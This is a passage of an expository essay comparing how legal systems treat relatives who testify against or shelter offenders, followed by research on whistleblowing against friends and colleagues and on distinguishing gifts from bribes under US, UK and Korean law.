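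Legal protection also depends on how closely the family members are related. A German court can make a cousin testify, because the right to refuse in section 52 of the Code of Criminal Procedure doesn't cover cousins. Japan also requires cousins to testify, but Article 105 of its Penal Code defines relatives much more broadly, so a court may waive punishment for a cousin who hid the offender.

The American rule for spouses comes from *Trammel v. United States* (1980). A man accused of smuggling heroin tried to stop his wife from testifying against him, and an earlier ruling would have let him. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that a wife could refuse to testify, but that her husband couldn't stop her if she was willing. The privilege exists to protect marital harmony, and the Court thought there was little left to protect once a wife was willing to testify against her husband. This reasoning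 is less convincing when prosecutors have offered her immunity, as they had in this case, because she may still love her husband and be testifying to avoid prison.

Parents and children have no general privilege in federal courts to refuse to testify about each other. In 1998, the independent counsel Kenneth Starr made Monica Lewinsky's mother testify to a grand jury that was investigating President Clinton's relationship with her daughter. Some lawyers called this an aberration, but Markel and colleagues report that prosecutors regularly question relatives. One of them, Jennifer Collins, had been a federal prosecutor for seven years. A mother who tells a grand jury that she doesn't know where her son was on the night of a crime will find it hard to give him an alibi at trial.

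Markel and colleagues counted fourteen American states that exempted relatives from liability for hiding an offender and four that reduced their liability. Most of the fourteen covered parents, children and siblings as well as spouses. The old common law excused only a wife who hid her husband, because it presumed he had forced her. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, has no family exemption, partly because its drafters reasoned that a judge could take the relationship into account at sentencing.

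### The driver's wife, brother and friend

Suppose prosecutors charge the speeding driver with injuring the pedestrian and call his passenger as a witness. The passenger may be his wife, his brother or a friend.

| Passenger | England and Wales | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | May refuse to testify, unless the pedestrian was under 16 | May refuse to testify | Must testify, but not under oath |
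| Brother | Must testify truthfully | May refuse to testify | Must testify, but not under oath |
| Friend | Must testify truthfully | Must testify truthfully | Must testify truthfully under oath |

In England, any of the three who swears that the car was going 20 miles an hour commits perjury, which carries up to seven years in prison. The wife's right to stay silent doesn't protect her if she lies. In 2003, the economist Vicky Pryce accepted the penalty points for a speeding offense that her husband, the politician Chris Huhne, had committed. Ten years later, a court sentenced both to eight months in prison for perverting the course of justice. Pryce had pleaded marital coercion, a defense open only to wives, but the jury rejected it, and Parliament abolished the defense in 2014.

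The German brother can say nothing. If he falsely tells the police that the car was going 20, he can't be punished for obstructing the case, because relatives are exempt, but a friend who told the same lie could be. If the brother repeats the lie in court, he commits a crime, although the judge may show leniency.

France requires the brother to testify but doesn't let him take the oath at trial if anyone objects. The crime of false testimony requires an oath, so he can say the car was going 20 without committing it. The judges know this and can give his word little weight. A German court gets no evidence from the brother, while a French court hears him but has less reason to believe him. With no other witnesses, either court may have to rely on skid marks and the pedestrian's injuries.

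All seven legal systems in the table require the friend to testify, so the driver has no right even to his friend's silence. Trompenaars's respondents who said he had a definite right to his friend's false testimony were claiming far more for him than any of these systems gives.

### Mutual concealment in Chinese law

Confucius's remark that fathers and sons cover up for each other became law under the Han dynasty. In 66 BCE, Emperor Xuan decreed that the state would not punish children who hid their parents, wives who hid their husbands, or grandchildren who hid their grandparents. He justified this by the natural affection between family members. But the edict gave less protection to parents, husbands and grandparents who hid a junior relative. If the offender faced death, officials had to refer the case to a higher authority. Natural affection would equally justify protecting a father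 who hides his son, so the edict evidently also served to uphold rank within the family.

The Tang Code of 653 made concealment mutual and extended it to everyone in a household and to close relatives outside it, including first cousins on the father's side. More distant relatives received a lighter punishment than strangers for concealing a crime. Officials could not make relatives testify if the code allowed them to conceal each other's crimes. None of this applied to rebellion or treason.

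The code also turned permission to stay silent into a duty. A son who denounced his father for an ordinary crime faced death by strangulation. While permission protects a son from officials who want to use him against his father, a duty protects the father from his son, even if the father has robbed or beaten someone and the son wants to put it right.

Later dynasties kept the rule, and Taiwan still punishes people less for hiding an offender who is a relative. On the mainland, the Communist Party abolished the Nationalist government's codes in 1949, and the criminal laws of 1979 contained no family exemption. Between those years, political campaigns urged people to denounce their relatives. In 1970, a teenager called Zhang Hongbing reported his mother for criticizing Mao at home. The authorities executed her within two months, and he has since publicly expressed remorse.

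The rule partly returned in 2012, when an amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law gave courts the power to force witnesses to attend a trial but exempted the defendant's spouse, parents and children, though not brothers and sisters. The exemption covers only attendance, so the police can still question a wife and prosecutors can use her statement without her. It was meant to spare families, but it made it harder for the politician Bo Xilai to defend himself at his corruption trial in 2013. The court heard recorded testimony from his wife, Gu Kailai, who declined to appear, and Bo couldn't question her.

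China last amended its Criminal Procedure Law in 2018, and the legislature began considering a 55-article revision on November 2, 2026, according to Global Times' *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). The Xinhua reporters 孙, 李 and 刘 (2026), in *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改*, describe two proposals about witnesses. The first would make a major change in a witness's account a ground for requiring her to attend court. The second would bar a court from basing its verdict on a witness's earlier statement if she refused to come when called and the court couldn't confirm that the statement was true. If courts applied the second proposal to relatives who are exempt from compelled attendance, it would help a defendant in Bo's position, but only when the court doubted the statement.

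### Why let relatives stay silent?

One argument against forcing relatives to testify is that it is futile because they will lie. The American experiments on shielding offenders lend this some support, since closeness made the most difference when the crime was severe. But in a 1990 *USA Today* poll of 305 adults, reported by Markel and colleagues, 79 percent said they would turn in a relative accused of murder, and only 8 percent said they wouldn't. The newspaper conducted the poll just after a notorious case in Boston in which a man had killed his pregnant wife, and one criminologist thought that respondents were saying what they would have liked that man's family to do. Still, prosecutors wouldn't regularly question relatives if they got nothing but lies. The risk of lying is therefore a poor reason to do without relatives' evidence, though it is a reason to treat that evidence with caution.

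A better argument for exempting relatives from testifying is that forcing them to do so is cruel. A mother called to testify against her child must help imprison the child, lie and risk prison herself, or refuse to answer and go to jail. Even a relative who comes forward willingly can suffer badly, as David Kaczynski did when he learned that prosecutors wanted his brother executed. But a victim's mother suffers too, and a conviction may depend on the relative's testimony. The case for exempting relatives is much stronger when the court has other evidence.

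A third argument is that people need someone they can confide in. A boy who fears that his mother might have to repeat what he tells her may not tell her about a theft, and then she can't persuade him to return the goods. This argument supports protecting confidences, but not what a relative happened to see. The driver's wife learned his speed by looking at the speedometer, and would have learned it even if he had never confided in her.

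The case of Zhang's mother illustrates the argument from distrust of informers, which Guo Qiyong made in defense of the Confucians. The state could punish her for something she had said at home only because her family reported her. But much of the protection families need from such a state comes from having no duty to report, which doesn't require an exemption for relatives. England and Japan, for example, impose no general duty to report on anyone.

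### The objections in *Privilege or Punish*

Markel, Collins and Leib developed their case against such exemptions in the book *Privilege or Punish* (2009). In the earlier article, they objected that family exemptions let guilty people escape, treat people without families unequally, have often supported men's power over women, and may encourage relatives to commit crimes together. They proposed a "Spartan presumption" against any benefit that criminal law gives people because of their family ties. To overcome it, the state would generally need a compelling interest, and would have to show that a rule that ignored family status couldn't serve that interest equally well.

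On this test, they would abolish or greatly reduce testimonial privileges and exemptions for relatives who hide offenders. They would keep arrest procedures that take account of an offender's children, because these do little or nothing to hinder justice.

The objection that guilty people escape is strongest against exemptions for hiding offenders, because relatives who help an offender may destroy evidence that the police could have found if the relatives had only stayed silent. In Minnesota, a mother came home to find that her son had just shot an acquaintance in her kitchen, and she helped him dump the body in an alley. Prosecutors charged her as an accomplice. Neighboring Wisconsin was one of the fourteen states that exempted relatives from prosecution for hiding offenders, though she might still have been charged there with hiding a body.

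The claim that exemptions encourage crime is more speculative. A gang might prefer to recruit brothers because the law protects them, but it might prefer brothers anyway because they trust each other.

Abuse at home undermines the argument from family trust, because the victim belongs to the family too. In 2002, about 22 percent of murders in the United States were committed by a relative of the victim. Some exemptions for relatives are limited in cases of abuse. Florida's doesn't cover a relative who helps someone accused of abusing, neglecting or murdering a child, unless the court finds that the relative is also a victim of domestic violence. English courts can likewise force a wife to testify if her husband is accused of assaulting her. That makes it harder for him to blame her for testifying, but it also takes the decision away from her, and she may know better than the prosecutor what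 he will do to her afterward.

### Theft within Korean families

Article 328 of South Korea's Criminal Act once protected offenders directly, by barring courts from punishing someone for stealing from a spouse, parent or child, or from a relative in the same household. The exemption dated from 1953, according to The Blue Roof's *Familial immunity for economic crimes held unconstitutional*. It also covered fraud and extortion but not robbery or property damage, according to Asia Business Daily. Its defenders could say that families should settle quarrels over money themselves.

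That assumes family members can stand up for themselves. One challenger of the law, a man with an intellectual disability, had accused relatives he lived with of taking his money, but prosecutors dropped the case because of the exemption. On June 27, 2024, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the provision down, reversing its own 2012 decision. According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun, the Court reasoned that the law exempted offenders without considering their actual relationship with their victims, and so violated victims' right to be heard at trial. The Court suspended the exemption immediately and gave the legislature until the end of 2025 to replace it.

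The Court upheld a separate rule for more distant relatives, under which prosecutors can act only if the victim complains. The legislature then extended this rule to close family. *Stealing from your parents is now a complaint required crime* (2026) describes a Supreme Court case that applied the new law to a theft from parents. The state can now prosecute a child who steals from their parents, but it must stop if the parents withdraw their complaint before sentencing.

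This resembles *Trammel*, because it gives the choice to the person whose interests the old rule claimed to protect. It works well for parents who want their money back without sending their son to prison, but less well for an elderly mother who depends on her son for meals and medicine, since he can press her to withdraw.

### Unmarried partners and friends

Family exemptions also leave out many people with equally close ties. Dutch authorities detained a woman for 13 days because she refused to testify about a fatal shooting in which her partner was the suspect. She had lived with him for 18 years and had two children with him. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that the detention did not violate her right to family life, partly because the couple could have married or registered their partnership.

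A formal test is easy to apply but can be arbitrary. In Germany, a witness who became engaged to the defendant last week may refuse to testify, but one who has lived with him for twenty years may not if neither of them wants to marry. France exempts people who openly live with an offender as a couple from punishment for hiding him, and in 2021 Italy's highest court extended Article 384 to unmarried partners. Both countries appear to be able to establish cohabitation. Markel and colleagues would go further. They argue that where the law needs to protect caregiving at all, it should protect the people who provide the care, whatever their legal status.

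Friendship is harder to check. If courts excused every witness who claimed to be the defendant's friend, they would lose testimony from many of the people who know most about a crime. In 1984, the American law professor Sanford Levinson suggested that the law could let each person name a small number of people who could refuse to testify against them. Someone without a family could then name one or two friends. A criminal could name his accomplices, though he would have to leave out his wife or his brother. The speeding driver's friend could lawfully refuse to testify if the driver had named him before the accident.

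## Reporting friends and colleagues

An employee who sees a friend stealing usually has to decide for herself whether to tell anyone, whereas a court can make a friend answer questions. Suppose Anna works for an engineering firm and notices that Ben, a close friend at the next desk, has claimed expenses for trips he never took. Most researchers define a whistleblower as someone who discloses wrongdoing in her organization to a person able to act on it, so Anna would be one if she told their manager but not if she told only her husband.

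Before Anna reports Ben, she has to notice the claims, decide they are serious, and weigh what she owes him against what she owes other people. She must then choose whom to tell and live with the consequences. She could stop at any of these points, so her silence alone wouldn't show that she was loyal to him.

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. Of these, 1,764 told someone with authority, 1,312 told nobody, and 601 told only family, friends, co-workers or someone they didn't specify. About 60 percent of the wrongdoing was waste, such as badly managed programs, and only 4 percent was theft, so most of those who kept quiet were probably not protecting a thief. Some doubted that the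 problem was serious or that they had enough proof. Each extra point of doubt on a four-point scale was associated with 17 percent lower odds of reporting.

### Essays on fairness and loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that people report wrongdoing when they rank fairness above loyalty. They first asked 83 online workers how much each value mattered to them, whether a fair or a loyal person was morally better, and which they would rather have as a friend. The participants then rated how likely they were to report each of seven offenses, from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing.

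People who preferred fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in willingness to report. Neither value predicted reporting by itself, which fits the idea that how people rank the two values matters. However, a weak effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 83.

In two experiments, Waytz and colleagues then tried to change the ranking by randomly assigning people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. The table shows how willing participants were afterwards to report an offender, on a scale from 1 to 7.

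| Offender | First experiment (142 people): fairness essay / loyalty essay | Second experiment (151 people): fairness essay / loyalty essay |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 / 5.37 | 5.29 / 5.17 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 / 4.99 | 5.03 / 4.74 |
| Close friend | 4.65 / 3.96 | 4.34 / 3.84 |
| Close relative | 4.44 / 3.56 | 4.04 / 3.45 |
| Average | 4.98 / 4.47 | 4.67 / 4.30 |

The average differences correspond to *d* values of 0.47 and 0.36. The essays had little effect when the offender was a stranger, presumably because few people think they owe strangers loyalty. Even after praising fairness, participants were at least a point less willing to report a relative than a stranger.

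Another 135 people recalled a time when they could have reported someone they knew. Readers of their accounts found that fairness played a part for 44 of the 61 who reported, and loyalty for 36 of the 74 who didn't. About half of those who stayed silent gave no sign of loyalty in their accounts. People may also cite whichever value makes their past decision look better.

The last experiment came closest to real reporting. After writing about fairness or loyalty toward fellow workers, 157 people saw sloppy work that another worker had supposedly done. They rated whether the researchers should block him from future studies and whether he had broken any rules. The fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72. But someone can think he broke a rule without wanting to report him. None of the experiments included a group that wrote about a neutral subject, so the fairness essays may have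 encouraged reporting or the loyalty essays may have discouraged it.

Later experiments with the same kind of essay found smaller effects. In *Conflicting Loyalties*, van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) tested 393 people and then 192 on similar tasks. The fairness groups were slightly more willing to report, but both differences were below 0.2 standard deviations and neither was statistically significant.

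Van Houwelingen and colleagues argue that loyalty can also favor reporting, because people belong to larger groups that the offender harms. They expected that people would have these larger groups in mind when they thought about an offense more abstractly. In their second experiment, participants who had written about loyalty were indeed harsher on a worker whose offense was a year old (5.09) than on one whose offense was a day old (4.44). But those who had written about fairness were more lenient about the older offense by the same amount, which the researchers had not predicted. Their theory describes a real conflict, but the evidence for it is thin.

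### What federal employees meant by loyalty

Dungan and colleagues used the federal survey to compare moral concerns with 12 other influences, such as job satisfaction and fear of reprisal. A one-point increase in concern for others was associated with 32 percent higher odds of having reported wrongdoing, and a one-point increase in loyalty with 12 percent lower odds. The loyalty result became only marginally significant after they controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Fear of reprisal predicted whether people said they would report wrongdoing, but not whether they said they had reported it.

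Dungan and colleagues interpret the second result as loyalty to the organization. But they measured loyalty by asking whether people would worry about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal. Someone could score high because she cared about the agency, cared about a friend, or feared being shunned by her co-workers. Their measure of concern for others even included willingness to make sacrifices "for the good of the agency", which sounds like loyalty to an employer.

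The survey is therefore weak evidence that devotion to an employer keeps people quiet. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, reports ten studies that suggest the opposite, since employees who were more committed to their organization were more willing to report wrongdoing.

### Friends, bosses and close teams

*Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants, that measured intentions to report wrongdoing. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to (*d* = −0.46), but more willing to report someone near their own rank than someone more senior (*d* = 0.34). They were most willing to report an equal who wasn't a friend. But people most easily befriend colleagues of their own rank, and Ben is both a friend and an equal.

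People in cooperative teams may be less willing to report their teammates but more willing to report outsiders. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, compared federal employees who thought their team had little spirit of cooperation with those who thought it had a great deal. The reporting rate for wrongdoers inside the team fell from 61 percent in the least cooperative teams to 48 percent in the most cooperative, while the rate for outsiders rose from 42 to 59 percent. Bergemann and Aven suggest that people who can count on their teammates' support are less afraid of retaliation.

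But people answered these questions after the event, and reporting a teammate may itself have damaged the team's spirit. A separate experiment with invented cases reduces this concern because it produced the same pattern. The two papers on the federal survey also give conflicting figures, which is harder to explain. Bergemann and Aven report that 51 percent of the wrongdoing occurred inside the observer's own team, while Dungan and colleagues report nearly 99 percent. The comparison of insiders with outsiders depends on the lower figure.

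Loyalty can also protect people we hardly know. *When Your Friend is My Friend* (Berry and Hildreth, 2025) reports 11 preregistered studies, which found that people loyal to a friend were more likely to support that friend's friend when he was accused of wrongdoing.

Attitudes toward whistleblowing differ between countries but also have much in common. Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2008), in *Cultural Orientation and Attitudes Toward Different Forms of Whistleblowing*, surveyed 759 students in South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. All three groups preferred an employee to report formally, anonymously and inside the organization, but how strongly they preferred this varied with nationality and cultural outlook. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which Americans considered whistleblowing more ethical than people in Japan, China and Taiwan did. However, when researchers asked about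 crimes outside work, Americans were more protective of people close to them than the Japanese were.

### Can anyone betray a company?

The philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a breach of loyalty that needs justification, because the whistleblower turns on her own team. Ronald Duska rejected this description in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985). He argued that loyalty belongs in relationships where people make sacrifices for one another without expecting a reward, as friends and families do. On his view, a company is not a proper object of loyalty, because it exists to make money and keeps its employees while they help it do so. An employee who exposes its wrongdoing therefore betrays no one, and she doesn't need an excuse for reporting a company that is harming the public.

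Robert Larmer replied in a 1992 article with the same title. He argued that loyalty doesn't have to be returned, and that loyalty to someone means acting in what one reasonably believes to be his best interests. Since continuing to do wrong is rarely in anyone's interests, an employee can report her employer out of loyalty. This argument is convincing when she warns the directors in time to fix a fault, but less so when her report bankrupts the firm. Most whistleblowers first report the problem internally. In the federal survey, only 87 of the 1,764 went exclusively to outside bodies such as the press, Congress or the police.

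Some whistleblowers do feel loyal to their employers. Sophie Zhang, who alleged in 2020 that Facebook had let politicians misuse its platform, said she was "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". Duska could answer that her loyalty to the company was misplaced, just as a customer's devotion to a brand may be.

Neither argument settles what Anna should do about Ben. They have the kind of friendship that Duska thought could call for loyalty, and she would be reporting him *to* the company. If Duska is right, Anna's case becomes harder, because she has no loyalty to the firm to weigh against her loyalty to Ben. She still has her contractual duties and her concern for whoever bears the loss.

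Larmer's argument applies more easily to friends. Anna may do Ben a favor by stopping him before he steals enough to go to prison. But this is mainly a reason to talk to him first and ask him to pay the money back, much as some Confucians think a son should remonstrate with his father. If Ben refuses and she reports him, he could lose his job and his home, and he may reasonably doubt that she did it for his sake. If he were faking safety tests on brakes, the danger to other people would be reason enough to report him, and she couldn't wait for him to change his mind.

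### Honor codes and police silence

Some institutions try to get people to report their friends by punishing silence. The honor code at West Point, the US Army's academy, says that a cadet will not lie, cheat or steal, "or tolerate those who do". A cadet who reports a friend can say he had no choice. But a cadet who stays silent risks punishment only if somebody can find out what he knew, and the rule gives friends a reason to hide things from each other.

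In *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed about 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students admitted to less cheating at colleges with honor codes and where they thought their classmates would report it. Colleges with honor codes also differ from others in their traditions and in how much they trust students, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a duty to report. The duty doesn't ensure that students report cheating. In 2020, West Point accused more than 70 cadets of cheating on a calculus exam after instructors, not classmates, noticed irregular answers.

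The Naval Academy lets midshipmen confront an offender without formally reporting him. Bergemann and Aven cite a study in which 30 percent of midshipmen there failed to report violations they had witnessed, out of loyalty to their peers. A private warning may be enough for a first lapse, but the academy then depends on a friend to judge whether the offender has reformed.

Police officers have an unwritten code of silence that works against the official rules. In *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (2000), David Weisburd and colleagues surveyed more than 900 American officers. About 61 percent said that officers don't always report even serious criminal abuses of authority by colleagues, and about two-thirds expected an officer who reported a colleague to get the cold shoulder. That threat is unusually serious in police work because an officer may need those colleagues to come when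 he calls for help.

The police code of silence has limits. For *The Measurement of Police Integrity* (2000), Carl Klockars and colleagues described cases of misconduct to 3,235 officers in 30 agencies and asked whether they would report them. Most said they wouldn't report a colleague for accepting free meals or for a minor accident while driving drunk, but would report one who took a bribe or stole from a found wallet. Agencies differed considerably, which suggests that silence isn't simply part of the job and that a department may be able to reduce it.

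### Protected channels and rewards

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is meant to make reporting safer. Employers with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive bans retaliation, and an employer who punishes someone after they report must prove that there was another reason. It also protects colleagues who help the person reporting. But it covers only breaches of EU law in areas such as public procurement and product safety, so a report about Ben's expenses would be protected only if national law went further.

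Many governments adopted the rules late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for the delay, so there has been little time to find out whether the directive increases reporting. The American federal survey gives some reason for caution, because employees whose agencies had taught them about their rights were no more likely to report wrongdoing. Those who did report, however, were more likely to do so internally.

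The United States also pays whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can usually receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where rewards are common because the government is a major customer, but only 14 percent elsewhere. The size of the gap suggests that money matters, though health workers may also report more because patients are at risk.

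Rewards may encourage false accusations. *Does Whistleblowing on Tax Evaders Reduce Ingroup Cooperation?* (Chapkovski, Corazzini and Maggian, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which employees could report a manager for embezzlement. Rewards and anonymity both led to more false reports and less cooperation afterward.

Their own experiment was more encouraging. They put 240 people in groups of five to declare income for tax, and in half the sessions participants could secretly name a group member for audit. The same groups then played a game in which members sent each other money. Secret reporting reduced tax evasion, and groups that had used it didn't send significantly less money afterward. With only 24 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust. The participants also had no friendships at stake, and those who were audited never learned whether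 someone had named them.

Outsiders often admire people who report a friend. Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024) describes experiments in which participants read about an employee who learned that a colleague was stealing computer code. They judged the employee more moral and a better leader if he reported the thief, even if the thief was a close friend. They also thought him disloyal. In another experiment, human-resources students considered people who reported wrongdoing more hirable. Employees got no moral credit for exposing incompetence or for turning in someone they disliked.

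But the readers of these stories didn't have to work with the whistleblower. In 82 percent of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify an employee who had exposed a fraud, that employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or being given different responsibilities. The law can forbid a manager to dismiss Anna, but it can't make Ben's other friends talk to her. A confidential channel won't help much either if she is the only person who could have known about his trips.

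## Telling a gift from a bribe

Ben's expense claims were plainly false. If a supplier had taken him on the trips as a guest, Anna might not have known whether there was anything to report. Gifts and bribes both tend to make people feel that they owe something in return. Between friends this sense of debt, or renqing, is mostly harmless. It becomes a problem when the person who feels it spends someone else's money or decides on someone else's behalf.

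### A gift worth a tenth of a wage

In *You Owe Me* (2017), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt tested whether a gift sways people who have nothing more to gain from the giver. There were 740 participants, all students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017). In each of 20 rounds, a decision-maker chose one of two producers' products for a client. She earned 20 tokens whichever she chose, while the producer she chose earned 16 and the other earned nothing. One producer, picked at random, also had a spare token, which he could keep or give to her. If he gave it to her, she received two tokens.

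The producer had to decide whether to give a gift before he saw the products, so his gift gave the person choosing a product no information about quality. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners each round, and producers never learned which product she had chosen. She therefore couldn't earn another gift by favoring the giver.

Each product was a lottery for the client. In one round, the giver's product paid 5 or 15 tokens with equal chances, and his rival's paid 13 or 19, so anyone acting in the client's interest would choose the rival's. In Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 version of the paper, which covered 356 participants, decision-makers who had received a gift still chose the giver's product in nearly half of such cases. When no one could give anything, decision-makers chose the worse product less than 10 percent of the time.

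Across all rounds of the published experiment, giving a gift raised the potential giver's chance of being chosen by about 29 percentage points, while keeping the token lowered it by about 15 points. An honest supplier may therefore lose business if officials know he could have given a gift and didn't.

Malmendier and Schmidt found that when decision-makers bought for themselves, a gift had no detectable effect on whether they chose a much worse product. They repaid the giver at a high cost only when the client bore it.

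In the 2012 version, decision-makers also estimated, almost exactly correctly, that they had chosen as their clients would have wished 64 percent of the time. They thought other decision-makers had done worse, much as Russians saw blat mainly in other people's dealings. But "debt" may be too strong a word for what they felt. Of the 15 who said the gift had strongly influenced them, 10 liked the giver better because of it, while only 3 clearly felt obliged to buy from him.

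Common remedies did little. Letting clients see the gift and the choice reduced the gift's effect by about 7 points, which could easily be chance, and also letting them punish the decision-maker made almost no further difference. Tripling the gift reduced its effect by about 13 points, though this result was barely distinguishable from chance. Even the larger gift was less than a third of the wage, so the experiment is weak evidence about an official who is offered an apartment. It is also weak evidence about a disclosure rule backed by journalists and courts, since the clients were anonymous fellow students.

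### Four tests and the cases that defeat them

Size alone doesn't distinguish a gift from a bribe, although it is the easiest thing to check. A driver who folds a banknote into his license before handing it to a police officer is offering a bribe, even if the note is worth little. A woman who buys her brother a car isn't bribing him just because he inspects taxes in another city.

A gift looks most suspicious when it arrives just before a decision. A patient supplier can avoid this suspicion by paying the school fees of an official's daughter for three years before asking for anything. The delay makes the exchange feel like friendship, as it did for Galina and Viktor.

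Openness counts in a gift's favor because people usually hide bribes. But a supplier that takes a whole purchasing department to a football final can improve its chances of a contract even if it publishes the guest list. And someone who secretly pays a proud friend's hospital bill may only want to spare him embarrassment.

The remaining test, much like Ledeneva's for blat, is whether the recipient returns the favor as a friend or through an office he holds in trust. The philosopher Michael Philips argued similarly in *Bribery* (1984) that a person takes a bribe if he agrees, for payment, to do what the payer wants instead of what his role requires. The other signs matter because a large, secret and well-timed gift suggests that the official will decide for the giver and not for the public.

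But Rania's uncle held no office when he telephoned the ministry. If a stranger paid him $5,000 to make the same call, he would be selling a public job, even though he gave only his own time and reputation. The test works only if one traces the favor to the department head, who may have received nothing. It can also be too strict. A nurse treats patients as part of her job, but a patient who brings her jam afterward hasn't bribed her.

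### What three laws require

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, the UK Bribery Act 2010 and South Korea's Improper Solicitation and Graft Act of 2016 combine these tests in different ways.

| | FCPA | UK Bribery Act | South Korea's 2016 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose favor may nobody buy? | Foreign officials, parties and candidates | Anyone in a public or business role that calls for good faith, impartiality or trust | Korean public officials, teachers and journalists |
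| What counts as a benefit? | Anything of value | Any financial or other advantage | Money, goods, meals and other benefits |
| What must the giver intend? | Corruptly to influence the official and so get or keep business | To bring about or reward improper conduct; with foreign officials, to influence them and win business | Nothing in particular, if the value is over 1 million won or the benefit relates to the official's duties |
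| May he pay to speed up a routine service? | Yes | No | No |
| Does local custom excuse him? | Only if written local law makes the payment lawful | Only if written local law permits it | Only within fixed price limits |

Under the FCPA, whether a gift is a bribe depends most on intent. The law covers "anything of value", with no minimum, so prosecutors have to show that the giver acted corruptly, meaning he wanted the official to misuse his position. The exception for facilitation payments covers routine acts such as issuing a visa or connecting a telephone, but never a decision about who gets a contract.

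American courts narrowly interpret the defense that a payment was lawful under local written law. In a 2008 case about bribes in Azerbaijan, a defendant pointed out that Azerbaijani law excused anyone who reported a bribe that an official had extorted from them. The judge held that being excused from punishment did not make the payment lawful.

British law also covers bribes between private companies. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect of someone in the recipient's role, even if the recipient works abroad. They disregard local custom unless a statute, a constitution or a published judgment supports it. The government's guidance says the law is not aimed at reasonable hospitality, but leaves companies to work out what is reasonable.

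South Korea uses monetary limits to tell gifts from bribes. Anyone who gives an official more than 1 million won (about $700) at once, or 3 million in a year, faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, and so does the official, according to *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Smaller benefits are also illegal if they relate to the official's duties, except for modest meals, presents, and contributions to weddings and funerals.

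The meal limit rose from 30,000 to 50,000 won in August 2024. *Gov't ups limit on meal prices under anti-graft law to 50,000 won* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that the anti-corruption commission justified the increase on the grounds that the old figure dated from 2003 and that farmers and restaurants were struggling. Transparency International Korea objected that officials should take nothing connected with their duties except in narrow circumstances.

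The Munich experiment supports the objection, because even tiny gifts changed decisions there. But a fixed limit lets an official turn down an expensive dinner by citing the price, without suggesting that his host is corrupt. The experiment couldn't measure this advantage.

The Korean Act is weaker on gifts that reach an official through his family. It forbids his spouse to accept gifts connected with his duties but sets no penalty for her. In June 2024 the commission cited this gap when it closed a complaint about a Dior bag that a pastor had given to President Yoon Suk Yeol's wife.

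### Jobs for officials' children

An official may care more about his son's career than about any present for himself. From 2006, JPMorgan's investment bank in Asia ran what its staff called the Sons and Daughters Program. Over seven years, the bank hired about 100 interns and employees at the request of foreign officials, which helped it win more than $100 million in business, according to Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures quoted in BankersOnline's *J.P. Morgan Chase & Co. to pay for hiring practices*. The SEC announced a settlement with the bank in *JPMorgan Chase Paying $264 Million to Settle FCPA Charges* (2016).

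The officials received no money, but a job for a son is valuable to his father, and American authorities treated it as a bribe to the father. Even if the father acted out of love and the banker out of courtesy, the father repaid the favor with the state's business.

Intent was harder to establish. Willkie (2016), a law firm's memorandum, describes wording that seemed aimed only at general goodwill. Six months later, the bank became exclusive adviser to the Chinese company concerned. The memorandum treats that sequence as circumstantial evidence of corrupt intent. It also notes that the bank hired the relatives of private clients in the same way, a practice the FCPA's bribery provisions don't cover.

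The Justice Department's *JPMorgan's Investment Bank in Hong Kong Agrees to Pay $72 Million Penalty* emphasizes that the bank hired "otherwise unqualified candidates". Hiring a capable candidate would be harder to judge. The bank would get a good employee, but his father would still owe it a favor, and better applicants without well-connected fathers might lose out. Because JPMorgan settled, no court decided how much the candidates' ability mattered.

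### A reward after the decision

James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought five trash trucks from a local dealership. The dealership later paid him $13,000. He said the payment was for consulting, while prosecutors said it was for the contracts, according to Dykema's *Decision Alert* (2024).

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the federal law under which Snyder was convicted covers bribes to state and local officials but not gratuities, which are rewards given for past acts without prior agreement. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Applies Only To Quid Pro* (2024) quotes the Court's examples, which include gift cards, lunches and framed photos. The statute mentions officials who intend to be "influenced or rewarded", and the three dissenters thought this plainly covered Snyder.

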